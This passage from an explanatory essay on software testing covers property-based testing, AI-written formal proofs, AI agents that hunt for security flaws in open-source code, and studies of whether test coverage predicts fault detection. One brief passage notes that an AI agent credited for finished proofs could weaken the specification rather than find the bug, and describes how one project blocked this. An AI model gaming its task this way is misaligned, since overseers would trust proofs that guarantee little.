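def test_swap(balance, amount, limit):
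    assert (may_withdraw(balance, amount, limit)
            == may_withdraw(limit, amount, balance))
```

The first line makes the tool generate three amounts for each test. Amounts drawn from all 32-bit integers would almost never expose the fault. About one in twelve combinations (110 of 1,331) breaks the rule if the tool draws the amounts from 0 to 10. Property-based tools let the programmer choose the range of inputs as well as the rule.

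A rule for correct output can easily be incomplete. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, introduces property-based testing with a test for a sorting function. The test generates random lists and checks that each item in the result is no larger than the next. But a function that always returned an empty list would pass. A full test would also check that the result contains the same items as the original list.

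At a 2025 workshop, Maaz and colleagues presented an AI agent that works out such rules itself. It reads a function's name, comments, documentation and the code that uses it, then proposes properties and tests them with Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the code or the test is at fault. It also re-examines tests that pass. In one case it found that its test was catching and ignoring every error, and after it fixed the test, it found a bug.

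The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. The researchers chose 50 to review by hand and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. They then had a language model score all the reports, and of the top-scoring ones, 86% were valid and 81% were both valid and worth reporting. These figures come from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, so current models might do considerably better.

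One of the confirmed bugs was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, even though that distribution contains only positive ones. The agent used this fact as the basis for its test. A crash detector would not have caught the negative numbers, and a person looking at one sample would probably have seen nothing wrong. The agent's proposed fix was incorrect, but the researchers traced the error to a calculation that lost precision, and NumPy's maintainers accepted their correction.

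The researchers also reported that python-dateutil's function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from a difference between calendar systems. The rule that Easter falls on a Sunday was therefore wrong for what this function was meant to return, even though it seems safe.

### Proving that no input breaks the rule

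Property-based testing tries only a sample of the possible inputs, while a formal proof covers them all. It starts from an exact mathematical description of what the program does and derives the rule step by step. A small program called a kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. For the withdrawal check, the rule could be:

for all b, a and l: may_withdraw(b, a, l) is true ⇔ (a ≤ b and a ≤ l)

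Nobody could prove this about the faulty function, because it is false when a = b and a ≤ l. Trying to prove it would therefore reveal the fault without anyone having to guess the right input. But someone could easily prove that the faulty function always returns without crashing.

Until recently, proofs about real software took a great deal of expert work. The best-known example, a proof about the operating-system kernel seL4, took years, though the kernel has only about 8,700 lines (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem published proofs, written by Anthropic's model Claude, about 123 of the libraries in OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that proof is becoming practical for ordinary software.

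EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that researchers turned the expected outcomes of existing fuzz tests into properties of the compiled programs. Claude then wrote proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked them. For 239 entry points, the proofs establish that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks.

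These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The program is a single-threaded, self-contained file compiled for RISC-V processors. Most personal computers and phones use other kinds of processor, and a compiler could introduce a mistake when it translates the same source code for them.
- The operating system behaves like the researchers' model of Linux.
- The program has a fixed amount of memory.
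- The input enters through one of the 239 entry points, so the proofs don't cover every way of using the libraries.

Other researchers are working on the first of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the kind of processor in most PCs and servers.

Claude also found bugs while trying to write the proofs. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Fuzzers with sanitizers can usually recognise memory errors like this, so the fuzzers here had probably never triggered it. Such bugs are therefore stronger evidence for covering more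 inputs than for better oracles. OpenNET also mentions some logic errors, which fit the case for better oracles more closely.

If the proofs' assumptions hold, no fuzzer could find another crash through those entry points, however long it ran. The libraries could still return wrong answers, because "exits normally" only rules out crashes.

The exception is a driver that asserts something about the result. A proof for a driver like C-Blosc2's checksum test would establish that the two ways of calculating the checksum agree on every input in the allowed range, while a proof for one like its compression test would establish only that compression doesn't crash. If the 239 entry points resemble the drivers that Qian and colleagues inspected, about four in five don't check whether the library worked correctly.

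Proofs can establish much more than the absence of crashes when someone supplies a stronger rule. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and a program could violate it on every message without crashing.

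### Who writes the rule

The main objection to relying on better oracles is that someone still has to know the right rule and write it correctly. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue that this is now the bottleneck, since AI has made proofs much easier to produce.

The mathematical description may not match the program. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem avoid much of this problem because they concern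 the compiled program, although they still rely on models of the processor and Linux.

The rule may also fail to express what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark that includes deliberately false statements. One is "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A language model translated the statement into formal mathematics but specified that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A kernel would accept a proof of it, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

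Proofs also don't cover anything outside their mathematical description. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author fuzzed a formally verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow. The bug was outside the verified code, in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run.

A rule that is too weak can do more harm than one that is too strict. An overly strict rule causes false alarms, which waste time but at least lead someone to look, as happened with the date of Easter. When the rule is too weak, the test passes or the proof succeeds despite the bug, and people may trust the program more than before. An AI agent that gets credit for finished proofs could make this worse, because weakening the rule is often easier than finding the bug.

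One reply from supporters of better oracles is that a useful rule can be much simpler than a full account of the right answers. The swap test finds the fault in the withdrawal check without specifying when the bank should approve a withdrawal. But the test is valid only if the bank intends to treat the balance and the limit alike. If the bank wanted customers to keep at least a penny in their accounts but let them withdraw right up to the limit, the swap test would raise a false alarm.

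Testers can also test the rules. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the mathematical description and the real program on the same generated inputs and looking for differences, which is differential testing again. This takes little effort and catches some mistakes, but it can't prove that the two match. Planting faults helps to find weak rules. If a programmer changes `<=` to `<` in a correct withdrawal check, the swap test can catch the change but the doubling test can't. The empty list would expose the gap in the sorting test in the same way.

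A rule is often much shorter than the work that depends on it. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. People have to trust only the shorter part, though that is still some 500 pages at 50 lines a page, and a mistake in it could undermine the whole result. Chaudhuri and colleagues had people guide the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specifications, so an agent couldn't make its task easier by changing what it had to prove.

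These replies work best when the rule is already written down, as with a file format or an industrial protocol. Most programs have no such document, and many of their rules exist only in the code, scattered comments and their developers' memories. The agent that tested Python libraries had to infer its rules from that kind of material. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code depends on an unstated assumption, as the Easter function did, only the maintainers can decide the correct rule.

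## The case for reasoning about what code is meant to do

A reviewer can find the fault in the withdrawal check without a failing test. The function's name and three inputs suggest what it is for, and customers can normally withdraw their full balance. The reviewer only has to notice that `amount < balance` prevents this. They can then write the test (100, 100, 200), already knowing that the answer should be yes.

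Reasoning here provides both an input that triggers the fault and the rule for recognising the result as wrong. A tool can also use reasoning for just one of these. It might work out which input will make a program read memory it doesn't own, and rely on a sanitizer to confirm the invalid read. Or it might work out a rule and have a fuzzer look for inputs that break it.

### How an agent searches for bugs

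Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in open-source software. The model worked as an agent, meaning that it could open files, run commands and decide what to do next. The search had these steps:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
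2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1. One that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.
3. Separate copies of the agent each started from a different file, beginning with the highest-rated. Without this step, hundreds of copies might have found the same bug.
4. Each agent read the code and formed a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
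5. It ran the program to confirm or reject the hypothesis, adding debugging code where that helped. If the hypothesis failed, it went back to reading.
6. It either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report, with an input and instructions for reproducing the failure.
7. A new agent read the report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting. This removed bugs that were technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

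People then checked the most serious reports before sending them to the software's maintainers.

This process found flaws that had gone undetected for decades, including some in the operating system OpenBSD and in FFmpeg. The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all were real. In these searches, the model used reasoning to choose the input, and the sanitizer supplied the rule for what counted as an error.

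Mythos Preview also found logic bugs, such as ways to log in without a password or to become an administrator without permission. Recognising these failures requires knowing that a login function should admit only authorised users. Carlini and colleagues write that the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it does. But they could publish few details because most of the bugs were still unpatched. They also say they had no near-perfect way to check these reports. So they have stronger evidence that the model can choose inputs than that it can supply the rules code should follow.

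### From Big Sleep to the systems of 2026

Google's early project in this area, Naptime, became Big Sleep in 2024. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) reports that Big Sleep's agents start from known bugs and look for new ones. They have found flaws in the SQLite database and in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, but Google has not published the system's design. In 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, which went through about 12,000 lines of code, to find a new flaw in the Linux kernel (Beebom, *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*).

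The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested the idea on a larger scale between 2023 and 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in well-known open-source projects. Team Atlanta won, followed by Trail of Bits and Theori. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, Atlantis, as centred on fuzzing. Its language models helped the fuzzers by choosing targets, writing seeds in the right format and trying to trigger faults in code the fuzzers had reached.

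Language models played a larger role in later systems. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system later built by the team that finished fourth in the contest. One agent divides the program by what its parts do, such as reading one section of an image file. Another examines the functions one at a time and records "suspicious points", each describing a possible flaw and the conditions for it. A third discards those it is certain are wrong. A fourth writes code that generates test inputs, and while it plans its next attempt, a fuzzer mutates the inputs that failed. The system counts a flaw as real only if an input reliably makes a sanitizer report an error.

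One flaw in the contest shows how reasoning can help choose inputs. A program used the seconds of a timestamp to look up an entry in a list of 60, numbered 0 to 59. Official time occasionally includes a leap second, numbered 60, which made the program read past the end of the list. The program rejected most timestamps with a second numbered 60, but it accepted certain real leap seconds. After the agent learned that its inputs were not reaching the faulty function, it tried historical leap seconds until one worked. A fuzzer without information about leap seconds would have had to produce one of the accepted timestamps by chance, although the sanitizer would have detected the failure either way.

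FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 flaws in C and C++ programs from the contest's final, compared with 14 for the team's contest entry. The new version had newer models, and Sheng and colleagues told it which fuzz driver and sanitizer to use for each flaw, so not all of the improvement comes from the design. They also tried removing parts of the system:

| Version | Flaws found (of 40) | Hardest flaws found (of 12) |
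|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 9 |
| No background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| No tools showing what happened when the program ran | 28 | 1 |
| No testing and mutation of inputs aimed at suspicious points | 19 | 0 |

Inputs aimed at suspicious points in the code mattered most, but the agents also needed to see what the program did when it ran. Just reading the code rarely led them to an input that triggered one of the hardest flaws.

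On software outside the contest, the system found 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23 by the time of the paper. One vulnerability was in a library that converts text between formats. The existing fuzz driver called only the standard conversion function, which always sets aside enough memory for the result. An agent noticed a group of functions with `_safe` in their names, which let the caller decide how much memory to provide, and guessed that they might contain mistakes. The system then wrote a driver that called them with very little memory, and found a memory error within 12 minutes. Running the old driver for longer would not have found the error, because it never reached this code.

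Park and Yun's tool, AFuzz, starts from past bugs, as Big Sleep does. They call the method "agentic fuzzing", although it tests hypotheses instead of mutating inputs at random. One agent works out why a past bug happened, and a second looks for other places where the same mistake might occur. A third tries to write a test that demonstrates each suspected bug, and a fourth reruns the successful tests and checks the evidence.

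Most of the work with AFuzz was on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Big Sleep had previously found that one of V8's compilers stored a count in a field that couldn't hold numbers above 65,535. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler. The two pieces of code looked quite different, and the programs that triggered the faults were in different languages, so mutating the old test was unlikely to produce the new one. The agent's input caused no visible failure in the normal version of V8. In the debugging version, it broke an assertion, already written by V8's developers, that the count would fit.

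AFuzz worked through about 750 past bugs in a month and found 40 bugs in V8, three of which other people had already reported. Some of the 40 produced wrong answers, so the agent had to both trigger the bug and recognize that the result was wrong. For example, one compiler treated the subtraction 3 − i as i − 3, and a loop that should have returned 5 returned 2.

Another bug was in `parseInt`, a JavaScript function that turns text into a number and should return Infinity if the number is too large. For very long numbers in base 32, V8 keeps the leading digits and counts the remaining binary digits in a signed 32-bit integer. Each base-32 digit adds five to the count, so a number with about 429.5 million digits pushes the count past the maximum of 2,147,483,647. The count then becomes negative, and V8 returns 0. In base 16, each digit adds only four, and V8's longest permitted string is slightly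 too short to cause the overflow.

This fault had been in V8 since 2010. To trigger it, a fuzzer would need both base 32 and a string close to the maximum length, and the result would then be an ordinary 0. The agent found the conditions by working through the arithmetic, and the rule came from the definition of JavaScript.

Agents have also found many flaws in the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Carlini found several that attackers could exploit remotely, a type of bug he had never found before. it-daily's *Tracking down security vulnerabilities* lists results that OpenAI attributes to its Daybreak initiative, including 8 kernel flaws that leak information and 24 that let a user gain extra privileges. These counts show that agents can find bugs in heavily tested code, but they don't measure how many bugs agents miss.

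### Inferring a rule that nobody wrote down

When a program has no specification, a reader has to work out the rule from clues. Suppose the withdrawal check came with no statement of the bank's policy:

| Clue | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The name `may_withdraw` | the function decides whether to allow a withdrawal | someone may have changed the function and kept the name |
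| A comment, "customers can't overdraw" | the amount may equal the balance | the author may not have thought about the exact boundary |
| A help page, "you can withdraw your full balance" | the amount may equal the balance | the page may describe an older policy |
| A similar function, `may_transfer`, that uses `<=` | this one should too | the bank may treat transfers differently |

No single clue is enough to show whether the code is wrong, but if the comment, the help page and the similar function all agree and the code differs, it probably is. A reader who looks only at the code may conclude that the bank wants customers to leave something in their accounts. The faulty function follows that rule exactly, so the reader would miss the fault.

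A reader can also infer the right rule and wrongly believe that the code enforces it. Luo and colleagues give an example from Little CMS, a library that converts colours in images. An image's pixel format specifies how many channels each pixel has, such as three for red, green and blue, and this number should match the colour space. A function in the library compares the two numbers, but it skips the comparison for a special "any" format. A file could therefore specify 13 channels where the colour space has one, and the library would later read past the end of a four-byte buffer. An agent that reads the code may well judge it safe because the function seems to check that the numbers match.

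Most agents run the program only to test their suspicions. If an agent decides that some code is safe, it moves on, and nothing tests that decision. A second agent may not help much, because it can overlook the same special case.

Luo and colleagues built their tool, also called CODE-AUGUR, to test these decisions. It first reads the code, documentation and build settings, and notes which inputs an attacker controls and which values matter for security. It then goes through the program, and when some code looks safe, it adds an assertion stating the assumption behind that verdict, such as "the two channel counts are equal". A fuzzer then tries to break the assertion. If it succeeds, an agent decides whether the program has a bug or the assumption was wrong, and corrects the assumption if it was wrong.

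The assertions also make bugs easier for the fuzzer to find. In Little CMS, the channel counts differ well before the library reads the wrong memory, so the fuzzer can detect the problem without finding an input that triggers the memory error. For many rules about numbers, the tool also measures how close each input came to breaking the rule, which lets the fuzzer approach a violation gradually.

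In tests on two sets of known flaws, CODE-AUGUR with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 117 vulnerabilities, including many not in the original sets. Reading the code led directly to 54 of them, and ordinary fuzzer crashes led to 18. The other 45, more than a third, were found when a fuzzer broke assertions that expressed the agent's assumptions about the code.

Even a wrong rule can find real bugs, as happened with gpsd, a program that reads data from satellite-navigation receivers. It had room for 184 satellites, so CODE-AUGUR inferred that the number in view should never exceed 184. More than ten parts of the program copied the satellite count from incoming data without checking it, and a fuzzer broke the rule by sending a larger count. The developers first limited the count in one place where the program used it, then in the places where it entered. About four months after the first fix, they raised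 the limit to 230 because one type of receiver could legitimately report that many, so the limit CODE-AUGUR had inferred from the code was too low.

CODE-AUGUR also found 22 new vulnerabilities in seven widely used projects, and developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them. Several were logic bugs. In the networking tool chisel, for example, a rule meant to allow access to one address could also match longer addresses that contained it. Luo and colleagues checked every finding by hand.

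### Cost, chance and unclear intentions

Searching with agents is expensive. Carlini and colleagues ran their agent on OpenBSD about a thousand times for just under $20,000 and found several dozen bugs. The run that found the most serious bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. FuzzingBrain V2's successful searches averaged $19 for a single code change and $35 for a whole program, while its four failed searches cost between $119 and $379 each. Park and Yun could afford to process only about 24% of the past bugs they had collected.

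Supporters can reply that human experts are expensive too. *OverrideFuzz*, Qiu's bachelor's thesis (2026), argues that fuzzing became popular because machine time was cheap and expert time scarce, and that models able to read code weaken this advantage. Qiu expects the two methods to work together, with fuzzers trying many inputs and models making the judgements that require understanding.

Costs also vary widely with the model and the design. CODE-AUGUR's average cost per search fell from $45 to about $2 when Luo and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it still found about 100 vulnerabilities instead of 117. Starting from 100 past bugs, AFuzz's four agents found nine new bugs for $2,846, while a single agent doing all four jobs found eight for $1,189.

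Results also change from one run to the next. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that their agents had already found and repeated each search five times. Their best design found the bug again in only 32 of the 105 attempts. If every bug had the same chance of turning up, five attempts would find about 84% of them:

1 − (1 − 32/105)⁵ ≈ 0.84

They found 15 of the 21 bugs, or 71%. Two bugs turned up every time and six never did. Eight of the 15 turned up only once, which suggests that more attempts would find more bugs, just as a fuzzer probably has more to find when it has seen many paths only once. A single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. But this variation matters less for the bugs an agent reports, because anyone can check them by rerunning the input that triggers them.

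AFuzz also depends on past bugs. It found three, two and four bugs at three levels of effort when it could learn from them, and one, one and zero when it could not, on budgets of about $1,000 each. These numbers are too small to measure the effect precisely. New projects may have few past bugs, and owners of closed software often publish only brief descriptions of theirs. Past bugs from similar programs can partly substitute. Starting from V8's past bugs, AFuzz found 5 bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 14 in Safari's.

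The objection about intent is harder to answer. A reproducing input proves what a program does, but not that its makers wanted something else. This is largely not a problem for memory errors, or for `parseInt`, because JavaScript has a published definition. Many other logic bugs, like the Easter function, need a maintainer's decision, and there are too few people to check everything that agents report. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by 22 May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% of those to be real.

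CODE-AUGUR writes the inferred rules into the program as assertions, which makes them easier to check. A maintainer can read an assertion, correct it if necessary and keep it to catch later mistakes. But a fuzzer can expose a wrong rule only if the program breaks it. If an agent wrongly writes that the withdrawal check should refuse an amount equal to the balance, the faulty function will pass every test.

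## Whether higher coverage means more bugs found

Researchers have tested for decades whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults. Their results range from a near-perfect relationship to almost none, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Nobody has a complete list of a real program's faults, so most of these studies use mutation testing. A tool plants one small fault at a time, creating a changed version of the program called a mutant, and reruns the tests. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails, and its mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

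Suppose someone corrects the withdrawal check, so that it reads `amount <= balance and amount <= limit`, and writes three tests with assertions. (100, 50, 200) should return yes, while (100, 150, 200) and (100, 50, 20) should return no. These tests satisfy MC/DC, but they miss two of these five mutants:

| Mutant | Do the tests detect it? |
|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | yes |
| `amount <= balance` becomes `amount > balance` | yes |
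| the function always returns yes | yes |
| `amount <= balance` becomes `amount < balance` | no |
| `amount <= limit` becomes `amount < limit` | no |

The mutation score is 60%. Adding (100, 100, 200) and (200, 100, 100), which should both return yes, raises it to 100%.

Suppose someone deletes every assertion but leaves the calls to the function. The tests run the same code as before, so line coverage is still 100% and the tests still satisfy MC/DC. The mutation score drops to zero, because none of these mutants crashes and no assertion checks the results. In a larger program it would drop to nearly zero, since a few mutants would crash or run forever. Coverage depends only on whether the tests reach the code, while the mutation score also depends on whether they trigger the fault, whether the wrong state propagates, and whether an assertion detects it.

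Few projects lack assertions entirely, but partial gaps are common, as Rahman and colleagues found when they reversed decisions in code that developers' tests covered.

Mutation testing is much slower than measuring coverage because the tool reruns tests for each mutant. A large program can have tens of thousands of mutants, so few developers use the method routinely.

### Comparing test suites for one program

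Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and the tests their developers had written. They built 31,000 test suites by drawing tests at random from each program, making 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough. They measured each suite's coverage and counted the mutants it detected.

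They scored the suites in two ways. The raw score is the share of all mutants that a suite detects. The normalised score counts only the mutants the suite reaches, so it measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they run. In their example, one suite has 50% coverage and detects 80% of the mutants it reaches, while another has 60% coverage and detects 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, the raw scores are 40% (0.5 × 0.8) and 42% (0.6 × 0.7). The second suite has the higher raw score even though its tests check the code they run less thoroughly.

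The study reports Kendall's τ, which compares suites in pairs. It is the share of pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also has the higher score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. Groce and colleagues note that a τ of 0.30 makes the suite with higher coverage about twice as likely to be the better one as the worse one. At 0.80, it is nine times as likely. These are the results for statement coverage when suites of all sizes are mixed together:

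| Program | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (reads Microsoft documents) | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure (optimises JavaScript) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (draws charts) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (handles dates) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB's higher-coverage test suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the mutants in it. These suites still detected more mutants in total because they reached more of them.

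Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and to detect more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes then compared only suites with the same number of tests. The correlations fell in every program, to about zero for Joda Time. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. In general, coverage had a moderate correlation with the raw score and a low one with the normalised score. Some correlation with the raw score is to be expected, because a suite has to reach a mutant to detect it.

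Stricter kinds of coverage did no better, since statement coverage, branch coverage and a relative of MC/DC ranked the suites in nearly the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target, and they questioned whether requiring MC/DC for aircraft software improves its quality. However, their suites rarely reached very high coverage, so the study provides little evidence about software that meets the aviation standard.

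The study probably understates how much code developers' tests run without checking. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. For example, if a loop counts up from zero and stops when `index == 10`, changing `==` to `>=` makes no difference. Identifying these mutants by hand would have taken too long, so Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant the full set of tests missed was of this kind. They therefore excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants, including any that the tests triggered but had no assertion to catch.

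### Comparing projects

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce came to a much more favourable conclusion about coverage in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (2014), presented at the same conference. They argued that developers seldom choose between several test suites for one program, and usually want to know whether the one they have is good enough.

Gopinath and colleagues collected 1,254 Java projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many wouldn't build, had failing tests or took over an hour, which left 232 projects with both a statement coverage figure and a mutation score. Each project contributed one data point. They repeated the analysis with tests from Randoop, a tool that generates tests at random:

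| Coverage measure | R², developers' tests | τ, developers' tests | R², generated tests | τ, generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Branch | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Path | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

R² usually measures the share of the variation in mutation scores that coverage accounts for. The R² of 0.94 overstates the fit, because Gopinath and colleagues forced their fitted line through zero, which generally raises R². The τ of 0.82 isn't affected by this and is still high. On the fitted line, a typical project's mutation score is about 0.87 times its statement coverage. Accounting for the project's size or complexity did not improve the prediction.

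The contrast with Inozemtseva and Holmes comes mostly from the range of coverage being compared. Suppose one project's tests cover 30% of its statements and another's cover 90%. The second project's tests will almost certainly detect a larger share of mutants, since the first project's tests can't detect mutants in the 70% they never run. But if two random sets of 100 tests from a single project cover 41% and 43%, a few good assertions could easily matter more than the two extra percentage points. Coverage therefore helps distinguish well-tested projects from neglected ones but is a poor way to compare similar suites.

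τ also fell among well-tested projects, from 0.82 to 0.46 in the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage. The sample is small, but the developers of these projects are the most likely to be wondering whether they can stop adding tests.

The two studies also share a weakness. Mutation tools spread mutants fairly evenly through a program's statements, so a suite that runs twice as many statements reaches about twice as many mutants. Groce and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the GitHub study, warn that real faults may not be spread this way. Coverage could therefore be much more weakly related to real faults than to mutants.

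### Why holding size constant can mislead

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, set out to resolve the contradiction. Their team included an author from each of the two 2014 studies.

One objection to comparing only test suites of equal size is that it leaves out part of the benefit of using coverage to guide testing. A developer who sees an untested function writes a test for it, which increases both coverage and the number of tests and may also catch a fault. The number of tests is also a somewhat arbitrary measure of size, because a developer can put ten checks in one test or write ten tests with one check each.

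There is a statistical problem too, which affects studies that ask whether each suite detects one particular real fault. The answer is yes or no, while coverage and mutation scores vary continuously. If the continuous measure follows a normal distribution and a share p of the suites detect the fault, the correlation can't exceed

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. When half the suites detect the fault, the maximum is about 0.80. When 10% or 90% do, it is 0.58, which the usual guidelines would call "moderate" even though no higher value is possible.

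One real fault in Closure shows how much suite size affects the correlation. Of 6,068 available tests, 23 reveal the fault, so a random tenth of the tests contains at least one of them 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between mutation score and detection of this fault. It was 0.31 for suites containing 10% of the tests. For suites containing 20%, it was 0.12, because nearly all of them detected the fault. When the size varied between 0 and 20%, the correlation was 0.70. This finding undermines a 2018 study that applied Inozemtseva and Holmes's method to real faults. It doesn't explain Inozemtseva and Holmes's own results, because they counted thousands of mutants instead of checking for a single fault.

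Developers with a limited budget still need to know whether coverage is more than a stand-in for the number of tests. If it isn't, they can just count their tests. Chen and colleagues tested this on 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects with the developers' tests. They went through the tests in random order, kept each one only if it added coverage, and compared the result with random sets of the same size. They did this 100 times for each fault.

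On average, the tests chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. They did at least as well as sets of the same size chosen to detect more mutants, until there was no more coverage to gain. Choosing tests deliberately probably changes coverage much more than random selection does, which would explain why coverage looks more useful here than in the 2014 fixed-size comparisons.

But test sets reduced to only the tests needed to keep the original coverage lost much of their ability to detect the faults. Most test sets that kept the original mutation score still detected the faults. Many of the discarded tests ran no new code, but they used different inputs or checked different results.

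The best strategy was to choose tests for coverage first and then for mutants. Every test in this experiment came with a developer's assertions, so choosing a test for its coverage also brought in its checks. A new test that only runs the code would add the same coverage without any checks.

### Fuzzers with more coverage

Comparisons of fuzzers largely avoid the problem of differing assertions, because researchers can give every fuzzer the same oracle. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. Sanitizers produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 different bugs, partly by hand.

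Within a program, coverage and the number of bugs found had an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means a perfect match in order and 0 means no relationship. This correlation isn't decisive, because neither number can fall during a run and the two would tend to rise together anyway. The fuzzers reached most of their final coverage in the first 15 minutes. After that, small gains in coverage went with large increases in the number of bugs. Many of the later bugs may have been in code that the fuzzers had already reached.

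Coverage is only a moderate predictor of which fuzzer finds the most bugs. When Böhme and colleagues ranked fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly in both coverage and bugs found, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs on 11% of the programs.

This looked like a warning against judging fuzzers by coverage, but bug counts turned out to be unreliable too. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, whose team again included Böhme, repeatedly split the programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. They used the 2022 data, which came from Google's FuzzBench platform, and new runs on Magma, a set of programs into which researchers had put back 138 known bugs:

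| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Correlation, FuzzBench | Correlation, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| by coverage | by coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| by bugs | by bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| by coverage | by bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on one half of the programs predicted their bug ranking on the other half better than their bug counts on the first half did. Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's rank can depend on which few programs happen to contain bugs it is good at finding. On Magma, a benchmark designed for comparing fuzzers by the bugs they find, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well. Some of the disagreement in the 2022 study was therefore probably due to noise in the bug counts.

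These results support using coverage to compare fuzzers that share an oracle. They don't show that the fuzzers find most bugs, or that coverage predicts the discovery of logic bugs. FuzzBench counted only what the sanitizers flagged, and Magma used a special check for each known bug.

### Tests written by AI

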